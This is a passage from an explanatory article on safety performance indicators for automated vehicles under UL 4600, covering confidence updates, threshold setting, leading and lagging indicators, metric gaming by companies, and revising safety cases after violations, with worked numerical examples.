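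A change of surroundings causes a similar problem. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, observe that companies tend to either reuse all their old evidence or discard it. In their numerical example, the same car moves from winter to summer driving in one city, and the share of difficult scenarios falls from 14% to 9%. With 90% confidence that summer is no worse, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure substitute for about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it cannot resolve the doubt about whether summer is no worse. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep the software fixed in this example and leave software changes to future work.

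### Letting indicators raise confidence

The method of Herd and Heinemann credits good performance for any claim in a safety case, by updating the claim's belief, disbelief and uncertainty as indicator data arrive. For their cone detector, it works as follows:

1. A monitor examines ten camera frames at a time. A frame is a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance.
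2. The monitor converts the ten results into an opinion about the indicator, using the same formulas as for the test before release. Ten good frames give a belief of 0.83, no disbelief and an uncertainty of 0.17. With one violation, belief is 0.75 and disbelief 0.08.
3. The method fuses this opinion with the existing opinion about the claim. This amounts to adding up the successes and failures, so uncertainty shrinks.
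4. A "refuting challenger" then shifts belief in the claim to disbelief, in proportion to the belief that the indicator is violated. The operator comes from Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments*, which deals with objections to safety arguments.

The fourth step makes the method penalize violations more heavily than ordinary counting does. Suppose belief in the claim is 0.98 and uncertainty is 0.02, and the next window contains one violation. Fusion alone would lower belief to 0.97. If the challenger moves a share of belief equal to the indicator's disbelief, belief falls to 0.89. Belief would return to 0.98 after four clean windows with ordinary counting, but would take 49 with this method.

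In one of Herd and Heinemann's simulated drives, the detector missed several cones, probably because other cones hid them. Belief in the claim dropped, then recovered slowly, ending lower than it began but with less uncertainty. In a stretch without violations, belief rose and uncertainty fell. After a short night-time drive, some uncertainty remained because the drive produced too little data. The simulations show that the update behaves as designed, but they do not test whether a claim with a belief of 0.9 holds more often than one with a belief of 0.7. A company would need to know this before basing decisions on the number.

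The choice of indicator also limits what the rising belief means. A frame counts as a success if the detector finds more than half of the cones, a threshold far below its hit rate before release. A detector that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never cause a violation, and belief in it would keep rising. The monitor also counts a frame with no cones as a success, so belief would rise even when the detector had nothing to detect.

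Successive frames are not independent either. A cone hidden behind another in one frame is probably still hidden in the next, so ten frames contain much less information than ten separate encounters. Herd and Heinemann assume that windows are independent and plan to relax that assumption. They also suggest acting only when a drop in confidence persists, which would reduce false alarms but lose some of the speed the harsh penalty was meant to provide.

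Denney and Pai use an ordinary Bayesian update for their self-steering aircraft. In their example, a safety function that switches off a faulty camera system worked in 24 of 32 flight tests and then failed in 4 of 10 operations, which lowers the estimated probability that it works from 0.75 to 0.71. They also revise how often obscured runway markings create a need for the function. Together, these changes raise the model's estimated risk of leaving the runway by 49%. A gentler update can therefore still give a clear warning if it shows how the risk of an accident changes.

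### What justifies a threshold

The calculations above start from a budget. UL 4600 does not provide one, so the company has to find a number elsewhere and defend it in the safety case.

ISO 21448 lists several principles for setting a threshold, including that a new system should be at least as safe as existing ones, or should prevent more harm than it causes. Betschinske and colleagues work through the standard's example of automatic emergency braking, which sometimes brakes for no reason. Such braking should happen no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. To calculate this limit, engineers divide the total distance people drive by the number of these collisions, and can add a safety factor.

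This is a cautious limit, since most needless braking hurts nobody. Engineers can convert a limit on harm into a limit on the behaviour behind it by dividing by the chance that the behaviour leads to harm. Suppose the limit on harm is one injury per 100 million km. If another car is close behind in one case of needless braking out of ten, half of those drivers cannot avoid a collision, and one collision in five injures someone, then one case of needless braking in a hundred causes an injury. The car may therefore brake needlessly once per million km. Driving 3 million km without needless braking would support that limit at 95% confidence, while supporting the injury limit directly would take 300 million km without an injury. Counting the more frequent event only helps if it predicts harm as assumed, and an error in any of the three probabilities would make the threshold wrong.

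Human crash rates are an imperfect benchmark for self-driving cars. In *RAVE Checklist*, Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2024) cite estimates that fewer than half of human crashes involving injury or property damage reach police records. The federal reporting order for self-driving cars at the time covered crashes with any property damage. A threshold based on police data would therefore be too strict for a company that counted every minor crash. Scanlon and colleagues recommend making the two datasets comparable first, for instance by including only crashes in which an airbag deployed.

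*Alert levels calculation*, from the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, describes a way to set alert levels without an outside benchmark. The levels are one, two and three standard deviations above an indicator's average for the previous year. For a Poisson count that averages 0.5 a month, the standard deviation is 0.71 and the highest level is 2.6, so the third incident in a month would cross it. This is the same threshold as before, but crossing it here shows that the fleet has become worse than last year. If the fleet was already dangerous last year, this method allows the danger to continue.

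Even with an agreed limit on risk, the company has to choose an alarm threshold. An aircraft system that exactly met Denney and Pai's target for runway excursions would still exceed their limit of one excursion in a million taxi operations 26% of the time. A limit of three would reduce that to about 2%, but would also make it easier for dangerous systems to pass. The company has to weigh the cost of investigating false alarms against the harm of missing a problem, and the safety case should record how it did so.

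A single average can also hide who bears the risk. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* describes a thought experiment in which self-driving cars cut US road deaths from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but the remaining deaths are concentrated in a "risk hot spot". Koopman and Widen therefore require acceptable vehicles to meet several criteria, including not transferring risk onto vulnerable people. This is a reason to set separate thresholds for pedestrians, children or night driving, though there is less data for each. If a tenth of the fleet's driving is at night, the fleet must drive about 3 billion km in total to support the budget of one incident per 100 million km for night driving alone.

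## Leading and lagging indicators, and whether the leading ones predict harm

A lagging indicator measures harm or loss that has already happened, such as crashes or injuries per million km. A leading indicator measures conditions or events that engineers expect to precede harm. If a company logs how often its cars follow too closely, run stop signs or pass cyclists with little room, it has a chance to fix the cause before anyone is hurt.

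UL 4600 treats relying on lagging indicators alone as unacceptable and calls for indicators that predict mishaps (note 16.2.2.6.2, cited by Ratiu and colleagues). A lagging indicator changes only after a loss, and serious crashes are so rare that a fleet may drive hundreds of millions of km before it has enough of them to estimate their rate reliably. Perren, Reed and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, a report by the research company TRL for the UK Department for Transport, add that a severe collision can destroy the sensors or recorder meant to document it. The surviving data would then make crashes look milder than they are.

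The same event can be a lagging indicator of one kind of harm and a leading indicator of another. On his blog Safe Autonomy, Koopman gives the example of minor crashes, which help predict severe ones if the ratio between the two is known. Safety engineers in oil and chemicals use a similar scale. CCPS's industry guide *Process Safety Metrics* has two tiers for accidents, a third for near misses and a fourth for operating discipline and management.

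Prompt 6.5.1.3 of UL 4600 highly recommends that a company use leading metrics to estimate the remaining risk, compare the estimate with the lagging results, and keep recalibrating the leading metrics. This assumes that the leading metrics have some stable relation to harm.

### Precursors and broken assumptions

Traffic engineers usually mean a statistical precursor when they speak of a leading indicator. They picture road events as a pyramid, with a few fatal crashes at the top, more injury and property-damage crashes below, and a great many near misses at the base. If the proportions are stable, counting near misses gives an estimate of the crashes to come. *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) lists two of the most common measures:

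- **Time-to-collision** is the time left until two road users collide if neither changes speed or direction. A car 20 m behind another and closing at 5 m/s has a time-to-collision of four seconds.
- **Post-encroachment time** is the gap between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. If a car crosses the place where a pedestrian was walking one second earlier, it is one second.

In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (2015), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, defines a leading indicator differently, as a warning sign that a safety-related assumption has broken or become dangerously weak. Industry had spent decades looking for general precursors, such as maintenance backlogs and small leaks, with little progress. Leveson proposes deriving the indicators from the assumptions behind each system. Slides from the Flight Safety Foundation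 (2018) reduce the method to four steps for aviation: identify the vulnerabilities, identify the existing controls and assumptions, develop indicators, and plan future actions.

Leveson's main example is the pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which leaked methyl isocyanate in 1984. The operating manual required a refrigeration unit to keep the chemical cold. The plant was losing money, and someone switched the unit off, probably to cut costs. Staff then raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm, so it could no longer give an early warning. An indicator that showed whether the refrigeration was running would have revealed the broken assumption, and nobody would have needed statistics from other plants to interpret it. But the company would still have had to act on it. An audit two years earlier had listed most of the specific defects that led to the leak, and Union Carbide, the owner,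 did not make sure that the plant corrected them.

Leveson's approach would also suit the assumption that only a few robotaxis would need help at once, which failed during the San Francisco power cut. A company could track the highest number of simultaneous requests for help as a share of the number its staff can handle. This figure might not correlate with crashes in an ordinary month, but it would show how close the assumption was to failing. Safe Autonomy gives another example, a car designed to pass cyclists at two metres, with one metre as the hard safety limit. If the car consistently passes at 1.5 metres, it stays within the limit but isn't doing what its designers intended, and the underlying fault could be dangerous in other situations.

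UL 4600 contains both ideas. Its definition of an SPI, a metric whose threshold conditions a claim, is close to Leveson's, while the note on lagging indicators and prompt 6.5.1.3 are about prediction. A company needs data to show that more precursor events mean more harm later, but to justify monitoring an assumption it needs a sound argument that safety depends on that assumption. A camera's miss rate can be a good test of the claim about the camera but a poor predictor of crashes if other sensors make up for most of the misses.

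Leveson's approach also has weaknesses. Engineers can monitor only the assumptions they have identified, and the list can become very long, because she wants them to consider every assumption that could plausibly fail during the system's life, however unlikely that seems. Her reason is that estimates of likelihood are often badly wrong. For the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries, the assumed rate was one event in 10 million flight hours, but two happened in the first 52,000, nearly 400 times the expected rate. A long list can also hide a warning. NASA was collecting 600 metrics a month before it lost the space shuttle Columbia, and Leveson says none of them helped to predict the loss. She blames the lack of a structured process for choosing metrics.

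Her evidence also comes largely from studies of past accidents. It doesn't include plants that run for years with a broken assumption and never have a disaster, so it can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate.

### What the SHRP2 figures measure

In October 2026, the European Commission presented a paper on SPIs to the UN working group on automated driving. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, which catalogues vehicle regulations, researchers tested time-based and distance-based indicators on SHRP2, a large set of recordings of American volunteers driving. The data contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The researchers used the area under the curve to measure how well each indicator distinguished crashes from normal driving. Distance headway, the gap to the vehicle ahead, scored 0.883, and time-to-collision scored 0.832.

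The area under the curve is the probability that the indicator ranks a randomly chosen crash recording as more dangerous than a randomly chosen recording of normal driving. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect indicator would score 1. Distance headway ranks about 88 in 100 such pairs correctly and time-to-collision about 83, so both clearly contain information about danger.

The score does not account for how rare crashes are. Suppose a company chooses a headway limit that catches 80% of crashes and wrongly flags 20% of normal driving. A score of 0.883 allows roughly this if the values in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. If one stretch of driving in 100,000 ends in a crash, the limit flags about 25,000 harmless stretches for every crash it catches, which makes it useless as an alarm for individual crashes.

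Ratiu and colleagues list warnings that come too late as one way in which leading SPIs can fail. Time-to-collision is zero in every collision by definition, as Perren and colleagues note, so a recording that runs up to the impact is easy to recognise as a crash. But *HERMES* (2026), a paper on predicting conflicts at junctions with traffic lights, cites a finding that time-to-collision performs worse when it is used to predict more than about two seconds ahead. Two seconds may be enough for a car to brake, but an engineering team needs weeks to find a fault and release new software.

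To use headway to forecast its fleet's crash rate, a company needs evidence that months, software versions or fleets with more short headways go on to have more crashes per km. Sorting recordings of past crashes from recordings of normal driving does not test this. Headway might predict the crash rate even though it is poor at singling out crashes, because a rise in the average over millions of stretches of driving can be informative when each stretch is not.

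The drivers in SHRP2 were also human. A person who follows too closely may be impatient or distracted, and either could cause a crash in several ways. Software can follow closely without being distracted. It can also keep the recommended gap to the vehicle it has detected and still hit something it has misinterpreted, as the robotaxi behind the articulated bus did.

The choice of metric adds another uncertainty. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) compared about 30 metrics on normal driving and on crash and near-miss data, and found no dominant consensus among them. A fleet could therefore look worse than last year on one metric and better on another. The Commission plans to extend its analysis to more datasets and to field data, and has separately proposed adding leading SPIs to the UN rules.

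In 2022, Perren and colleagues at TRL found that nobody had yet established how leading SPIs for automated vehicles relate to risk, and that nobody could do so before deployment. They assessed 15 candidates, from hard acceleration to passengers' feeling of safety, and had to rely on expected correlations with risk, often based on human drivers. For immediate use, they chose proximity measures, disengagements, speed and acceleration data, and traffic offences. They believed that perception failures were closely linked to collisions, but included correct detection of objects only on their list for an ideal world, because it is hard to measure what a car has failed to detect.

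The SHRP2 figures strengthen the evidence from human drivers, but only records from automated fleets can fill TRL's gap. Those records are now growing quickly. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all at Waymo, describes a substantial influx of crash data.

### Predict, compare, recalibrate

To illustrate the procedure in prompt 6.5.1.3, suppose a fleet logs 1,000 near misses per 100 million km, and the company assumes, based on human driving, that one injury crash occurs for every 200 near misses.

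1. **Predict.** The company expects five injury crashes per 100 million km.
2. **Compare.** After 100 million km, the fleet has had 12. If the true average were five, it would have 12 or more only about once in 180 such periods, so the assumed ratio is almost certainly wrong.
3. **Recalibrate.** The new estimate is one injury crash for every 83 near misses.

The crash count limits how precise the new ratio can be. With 12 crashes, the 95% confidence interval runs from one crash per 48 near misses to one per 161. Logging ten times as many near misses would hardly narrow it. Even with a leading indicator, then, a company must wait for lagging data to know how dangerous its fleet is in absolute terms.

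A change is much easier to detect from near misses than from injury crashes. Suppose the fleet drives 50 million km a month and averages 500 near misses and six injury crashes, and a bad update then makes both 50% more frequent. Nine crashes in a month would not be alarming, since an unchanged fleet would have at least that many in about 15% of months. But 750 near misses would be far outside the normal variation of about 22 in either direction, if near misses are independent. The company would know within a month that something had changed, and if the ratio of near misses to injury crashes stayed the same, it could estimate the additional injuries before they happened.

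Near misses can predict the number of crashes only if the ratio between the two stays the same. An update that makes the car brake later could change that ratio, and the company would find out only by counting crashes again. Koopman has the same concern about ratios taken from human drivers, which may not apply to self-driving cars at all.

Perren and colleagues suggest a quicker check of whether a leading measure is worth collecting. Analysts sort the events that triggered it into actual harm, clearly risky situations and false positives. In their example, 10% of the triggers were collisions or other harm, 60% near-collisions or similar, and 30% false positives. They conclude that the measure has seven times the statistical benefit of counting harm alone, because 70% of the triggers are useful rather than 10%. A second measure, with 10% harm and 90% false positives, adds nothing to counting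 harm alone.

This check can weed out bad triggers, but the factor of seven seems too generous. It gives a near-collision the same weight as a collision, although how well near-collisions predict collisions is still in question. The check also starts from the triggers, so it leaves out collisions with no trigger beforehand. Perren and colleagues also recommend recording which measures were triggered before each type of event. This would help include those collisions, as long as the company learns about them from police reports or other sources when the car's own data are missing.

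### Measures that mislead

California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their mileage and their disengagements, the occasions when the safety driver took over or the system handed back control. Safe Autonomy calls disengagements "exactly the wrong metric" for the safety of road tests, because the dangerous moments are those when the driver should have taken over and didn't. Ranking companies by how far their cars drive between disengagements can therefore favor a company whose drivers miss more of these moments. Suppose two companies' cars each get into 20 dangerous situations, and one company's drivers intervene in all 20 while the other's intervene in 12. The second company reports 40% fewer disengagements, even though its drivers failed to intervene eight times when the public was at risk.

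Disengagements can still be informative if someone examines their causes. Koopman separates disengagements caused by a known type of software bug from ones that reveal a "surprise", something in the world that the designers had not considered. A count of surprises is close to Leveson's kind of indicator. Perren and colleagues also want to know whether the car reached a safe stop after each disengagement.

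Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, treat the Californian reports as one case of a wider mistake. Regulators collect data to monitor companies, and other people then use the data to compare how safe the systems are. Lin and colleagues describe four mismatches that can invalidate the comparison:

- **Construct:** the recorded event is not the property of interest. A disengagement is not a measure of safe driving.
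- **Exposure:** the counts lack a suitable denominator. Federal crash reports in the US don't include the distance driven, so a larger fleet will tend to have more crashes on record.
- **Domain:** the systems operate in different conditions. One company may test on quiet suburban roads and another in a city centre.
- **Capture:** companies differ in what they detect and record. One with better sensors and data links may report more crashes because it learns about more of them.

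Lin and colleagues make arguments about validity and add no new measurements. They mainly address comparisons between systems. A company that compares its own fleet with its own threshold knows the distance driven and uses one recording system, so it avoids much of the exposure and capture problem. It still has to show that the metric represents safety, and it faces the domain problem again whenever it enters a new city.

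The most serious example of a misleading metric comes from BP's oil refinery in Texas City, where an explosion killed 15 workers in March 2005. As *Identifying safety indicators for safety performance measurement using a system engineering approach* (2019) recounts, the investigators found that BP had a false sense of safety because it had concentrated on personal safety (preventing falls, cuts and similar injuries to individual workers) and neglected process safety (keeping dangerous substances under control). Leveson notes that the report on earlier incidents at BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland had warned that a focus on personal injury rates could have this effect.

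An injury rate is a good lagging indicator of injuries, but BP mistakenly treated it as a leading indicator of explosions. Handrails and protective gloves reduce the injury rate, but they don't fix faults that can lead to an explosion, such as a faulty level gauge. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, says that nobody can infer from the rate of lost-time injuries whether a process safety problem is developing. It considers leading process safety metrics useful for managing a plant but "not predictive of the future".

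Texas City also shows a limit of the pyramid. Minor events help predict serious ones only if they share causes. A robotaxi company that halves its scrapes in car parks has probably learned little about its risk of hitting a pedestrian at 60 km/h.

### When the metric becomes a target

A metric that predicts harm well can stop doing so once managers reward people for improving it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, hard braking might be a leading indicator of crashes because a car with poor perception detects obstacles late, and then either brakes hard or hits them. A company can reduce hard braking by improving the car's perception, which also prevents crashes. It can also program the car to brake more gently, which is much cheaper and lowers the count just as well. But the car then needs a longer distance to stop, so it may crash more often.

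A company can also improve the figure without changing how its cars drive. If it reports red-light violations per km, more motorway driving will lower the rate because motorways have no traffic lights. Partly for this reason, Perren and colleagues recommend other measures of exposure. For red-light violations, the natural measure is the number of signal-controlled junctions. They also warn that a company may choose a sampling method that favours its own operating conditions, so they want the regulator to specify the method. It is harder to decide who should set the thresholds. A manufacturer can fit them closely to its own vehicle and routes, while a regulator's thresholds make companies easier to compare but may suit none of them well.

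People can distort an indicator in good faith. Staff at Bhopal may have raised the alarm threshold because the alarm would otherwise have sounded all the time. An engineer who reclassifies a doubtful near miss may sincerely believe it was harmless. Leveson describes "defensive avoidance", the tendency to play down a warning that is stressful or conflicts with other goals. A company close to a launch date has many goals that a warning could conflict with.

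Recalibration can expose some of this distortion. Suppose the fleet with 1,000 near misses and 12 injury crashes per 100 million km reports only 500 near misses over the next 100 million km, but again has 12 injury crashes, when the recalibrated ratio predicted six. If six were the true average, 12 or more would happen only about 2% of the time, so the company has good reason to suspect that near misses no longer relate to crashes as they did before. But the company finds this out only after 12 injury crashes, and if it then adopts the new ratio without asking why it changed, the next change in driving or reporting will make that ratio wrong as well.

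Recalibration also depends on honest and complete lagging data. If the company reclassifies crashes as well as near misses, the ratio can stay the same while both counts fall. For a disaster that has never happened, such as an update that disables the brakes across a whole fleet, the company has no lagging data to recalibrate against. It can still monitor the assumptions it relies on to prevent such a disaster, for example by checking that every update goes first to a few cars and that engineers can withdraw it within minutes.

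## From a violated indicator to a revised safety case

*Learning Loops in the Age of AI* (Bosch and Olsson, 2026) observes that most companies have ample feedback from products in the field but do not automatically learn from it or act on it. UL 4600 also covers what happens after an SPI violation. According to Ratiu and colleagues' summary, clause 16.3.1 deals with collecting violations and metric data, clause 16.3.2 with improving the product, and clause 16.3.3 with using other data to improve the SPIs. Two further provisions tie the SPIs to software versions and updates.

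### One violation, step by step

Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2025), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, use the example of an automated truck that carries goods between logistics hubs. Its operational design domain (ODD) includes motorways and slip roads but excludes heavy snowfall. Because heavy snow can start during a trip, the safety case claims that the truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD. This holds only if the truck measures the road type and snowfall correctly, recognises that it has left its ODD, and carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as stopping at the roadside. Loba and colleagues suggest using the rate at which the truck fails to detect heavy snow as an SPI for the snowfall claim. The example below follows a violation of that SPI through the loop, using invented numbers.

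**Collection (16.3.1).** Suppose the safety case allows the trucks to miss 1% of heavy snowfalls. A truck can't log snow that it fails to detect. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same problem with cars that miss pedestrians, and suggests substitutes that engineers can measure while the car is driving, such as the perception software's uncertainty or the weather and time of day. For snow, the company can compare each truck's log with records from roadside weather stations. In one winter month, the stations record 2,000 encounters with heavy snow, of which the trucks missed 60, or 3%.

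Clause 16.3.1 covers the metric data as well as the violations. The company needs both, because it could not have calculated a rate from the 60 misses alone.

**Configuration (9.1.4.6.3).** This note requires SPI data to be linked to the software version. The link shows that the old software missed 12 of 1,500 heavy snowfalls (0.8%), while a version released that month missed 48 of 500 (9.6%). It would have been just as useful earlier in the month, when only one truck in 50 had the new version. The fleet average would then have been just under 1%, so the company would have seen no violation even though the new version was missing almost one heavy snowfall in ten.

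**Root-cause analysis.** The engineers first check whether the measurement is correct. A weather station on a hill may record heavy snow while the road below gets sleet. *CUBICS* (2026) similarly notes that monitoring can leave it uncertain whether a vehicle was in a given condition, such as rain or darkness. If the misses are real, the engineers look for the cause. Fratrik and Nneji list testing, operations, procedures and training data as places to look. The company may have run too few tests in snow, opened a mountain route or stopped cleaning the sensors often enough. Suppose the engineers find that nearly all the new version's training images of heavy snow were taken in daylight. They can't simply reinstall the old version, which the company replaced because it brakes too late for stationary vehicles.

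**Improvement (16.3.2).** The company adds night-time images, retrains the detector, tests it and releases it. It also has to check claims unrelated to snow at night. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes how one change to a safety case can have a "ripple effect" on other parts, and how hard these effects are to find in badly structured documents. For example, the retrained detector may mistake spray from other lorries for snow and stop the truck needlessly on a motorway. The claim that needless stops are rare then needs new evidence too.

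Under 14.6.2.2, when the company analyses how an update affects safety, it must also consider whether the SPIs need updating. Suppose the retrained detector can output "unsure", which the old one could not. If the formula for the miss rate does not count "unsure" as a miss, the rate will fall even if the trucks still drive on through the same storms.

**Other data (16.3.3).** The trucks already log wheel slip for traction control, but no SPI uses it. If the engineers find that the wheels slipped in most of the 60 missed snowfalls, they can add an SPI that counts trucks whose wheels slip repeatedly while the detector reports no snow. This SPI would give a result within minutes and also work on roads without a weather station.

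### Three ways to respond

Ratiu and colleagues distinguish between updating the safety case and its SPIs, updating how the fleet operates, and updating the vehicle.

A company that *revises the argument* leaves the vehicle unchanged. This is enough if the false claim was stricter than safety requires. Loba and colleagues expect such cases early in commercial operation, when thresholds still depend on untested assumptions. They call a change to these assumptions or thresholds recalibration. A structural update changes the claims themselves. In their truck example, the company's template for safety cases lacked the claim that the truck carries out the manoeuvre after recognising that it has left its ODD. If the company added the claim to only one safety case, the next one built from the template would still lack it. A new law or standard can also prompt a revision without any SPI violation.

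To *restrict operation*, a company can lower the vehicles' speed, use geofences to keep them out of some areas, or, in an extreme case, ground the whole fleet. Ratiu and colleagues also include changes to maintenance intervals in this group. The truck company could keep its trucks parked when heavy snow is forecast.

A company can also *change the system*, including its software, training data or sensors. This usually takes longest because the company has to test the new version before releasing it.

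Changing the threshold would not be enough for the trucks. Loba and colleagues explain that a truck that fails to detect heavy snow keeps driving in weather it was not designed to handle, and nothing triggers the manoeuvre that would make it safe. They suggest narrowing the ODD or changing the sensors, and making a structural update to the safety case either way.

Loba and colleagues also say that a deployed vehicle should never have an invalid safety argument. This is hard to reconcile with the definition of an SPI, since a violation means a claim is already false. Restricting operation is the quickest way to return to a valid argument. If the trucks stay parked when heavy snow is forecast, the argument depends on the snow detector only when the forecast misses heavy snow. The company can make that change within a day, fix the detector over the following weeks, and then lift the restriction.

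### Exposure during the repair

Suppose the company has 3,000 trucks, all now running the new version, and each drives 300 km a day. If the fix takes 30 days, the fleet covers 27 million km before the fix arrives. If the fault causes one injury per 10 million km, then unless the company restricts operation, it should expect 2.7 injuries in that time, with about a 7% chance of none.

Each day of unrestricted driving adds 0.09 to the expected number of injuries. The table assumes that parking the trucks when heavy snow is forecast removes 90% of the added risk.

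| Response | Expected injuries before the fix |
|---|---|
| Fix in 30 days, no restriction | 2.7 |
| Fix in 15 days, no restriction | 1.35 |
| Fix in 30 days, restriction after 7 days | 0.84 |
| Fix in 30 days, restriction after 1 day | 0.35 |

In this example, restricting operation after a week prevents more injuries than halving the repair time. Restricting it after one day prevents even more, but the engineers may not know the cause yet, so they may have to restrict more than necessary.

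Ratiu and colleagues note that the time available for analysis and response depends on the fleet's exposure. If a fleet ten times as large kept operating without restrictions during a 30-day repair, the expected number of injuries in that period would be 27. The larger fleet would also encounter 2,000 heavy snowfalls about ten times as fast, so its engineers would discover the fault after roughly the same number of injuries. But they wouldn't retrain and test a detector ten times as fast. As a fleet grows, the harm during repair therefore grows relative to the harm before discovery, which makes it more important to be able to restrict operation quickly.

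Grounding the fleet will increase the total number of injuries if human drivers take over the deliveries and injure people more often than the faulty trucks do. To decide whether to ground it, the company needs estimates of both injury rates, which it should prepare in advance.

### Dynamic safety cases and continuous learning

Engineers proposed linking operational data to safety cases before UL 4600 existed. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) used an aviation example to argue for managing safety proactively throughout a system's life. According to Herd and Heinemann, the paper's principles include proactively calculating confidence in the safety of ongoing operations and updating the reasoning behind it. Its four-activity cycle includes identifying sources of uncertainty and analysing operational data to update confidence in the affected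 claims. Denney and Pai describe this work as the first proposal to connect safety monitoring to actions that change the argument.

Revisions are a normal part of operation in a dynamic safety case, whereas the traditional safety case is nearly static. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) summarises the traditional view as holding that an argument was invalid from the start if engineers have to change it after the system enters operation. A company that accepts this view has a reason to avoid revisions, because each one looks like an admission that it should not have launched the system.

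The 2015 framework left much of the practical work open. Ratiu and colleagues say that early research on dynamic safety cases did not explain how to define monitors, collect the data, link violations to the safety case or respond to them. UL 4600 addresses some of these gaps with SPIs. *Build, monitor, and measure your live safety case in nLoop* describes a software tool that uses SPIs to keep the status of each claim up to date. If developers update the system after a claim fails, the evidence from the new version goes into the same SPIs. The tool can show that the claim about snow has failed, but engineers still have to find out why.

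*Continuous Learning Approach to Safety Engineering* (Johansson and Koopman, 2022) proposes applying the same kind of feedback to safety standards. Its method is modelled on DevOps, the software industry's practice of releasing frequent updates and learning from how they perform. A company would start with a deployment that is already safe, then trace the connection from its safety case to its engineering practices to what happens on the road. Over time, this could show which practices improve safety, which ones companies could drop, and what is missing. Johansson and Koopman want this approach added to future standards, including a later version of ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in car electronics.

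SPIs are the first phase of the proposal. Chambers quotes Johansson and Koopman as saying that existing standards seem to help, but that nobody knows exactly how, or how much each required activity contributes. Chambers disagrees. In his experience, the standards work because contracts require them, which forces companies to do what they already knew they should, such as writing down requirements properly and having the work checked independently.

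If Chambers is right, the benefit may come mostly from discipline, and comparing individual practices using field data could miss it. Such comparisons would be difficult anyway. Serious crashes are rare and companies tend to adopt many practices at once, so separating the effect of one practice from the others would take a lot of driving. A claim about a truck's snow detector is much easier to test than a claim that a particular kind of design review prevents deaths.

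The 2022 proposal requires the initial deployment to be safe, so continuous learning is not an excuse to release an unsafe vehicle and learn from its crashes. The company needs enough evidence before launch to believe its safety case, and field data can then correct the parts that turn out to be wrong. In a 2025 email reproduced by Chambers, Koopman likewise warns against moving to new methods without understanding why they should work, and then spending "decades of mishaps" making them good enough.

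### The argument for relying on SPIs

A company that uses SPIs to keep its safety case valid is assuming that they work. Ratiu and colleagues, who work mainly at Volkswagen companies and German universities, wrote out the argument behind this assumption, which UL 4600 leaves implicit. The top claim is that the SPIs are part of the company's safety management system and keep the safety case valid throughout the product's life. Three claims support it:

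- **The company defines its SPIs well.** Lagging SPIs cover every loss, incident and near miss at the level of the whole vehicle. Leading SPIs predict losses early enough for the company to react. Together they cover all the important parts of the safety case, and the company updates them when the vehicle, its surroundings or the safety case changes.
- **The company collects and analyses violations in time.** The collection system is dependable, and engineers look for the root cause of every violation. They use violations of lagging SPIs to update the estimated risk, and examine violations of leading SPIs for losses that might follow. They also look for trends and correlations with other data.
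- **The company responds adequately,** by updating the safety case, the operation of the fleet or the vehicle.

Ratiu and colleagues then looked for ways these claims could be false. They used a method from Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, in which engineers write a challenge to a claim and look for evidence during operation that would support the challenge. The method produced eleven challenges. To detect them, Ratiu and colleagues propose eight meta-SPIs, indicators that measure whether the SPIs and the company's response to them are working.

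| Area | Challenge | Warning sign measured by the meta-SPI |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | In an open world, no set of SPIs can detect enough of the ways a safety case becomes invalid | A loss with no violation lower in the safety case |
| Coverage | SPIs miss too many failures of their own claims; leading SPIs predict too poorly; the safety case is too large to cover fully | A violation high in the safety case with none lower down |
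| Analysis | Violations of leading SPIs leave too little time to respond | Another violation of the same SPI before engineers have analysed the previous ones |
| Analysis | Engineers cannot find the cause quickly or precisely enough | An analysis that ends without a conclusive cause |
| Analysis | Correlations between violations do not reveal every important change; other data do not improve the SPIs enough | Continuing violations that neither correlations nor additional data explain |
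| Response | The response comes too late or does not work | Further violations of the same SPI after the response |
| Response | The revised SPIs are not much better than the old ones | Violations high in the safety case that remain a surprise |
| Response | Restricting operation does not prevent losses | Further violations of the same SPI, or of a higher one, under the restriction |

**Coverage.** In the earlier example, a car overlooks pedestrians in dark coats while the SPI for its camera shows no violation. If the car then has more near misses with pedestrians than the safety case allows, a high-level SPI is violated but none below it is. Ratiu and colleagues take this as a sign that the company needs more low-level SPIs, such as one for simultaneous sensor failures. The meta-SPI can reveal the gap before anyone is hurt, but only if the company tracks near misses with an SPI. Otherwise,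 the first sign of the gap may be a collision.

Suppose an SPI is violated twice a month on average and engineers take 20 days to analyse each violation. If the violations are independent, there is a 74% chance that another will occur before the analysis is complete. Ratiu and colleagues treat such an overlap as a sign that the safety management system is overloaded and say that the company should take contingency measures immediately. Even if an SPI is violated only once a year on average, there is about an 8% chance of another violation during a 30-day analysis. A company with hundreds of SPIs would see such overlaps by chance, so it would need to decide how many to tolerate before treating them as a sign of overload.

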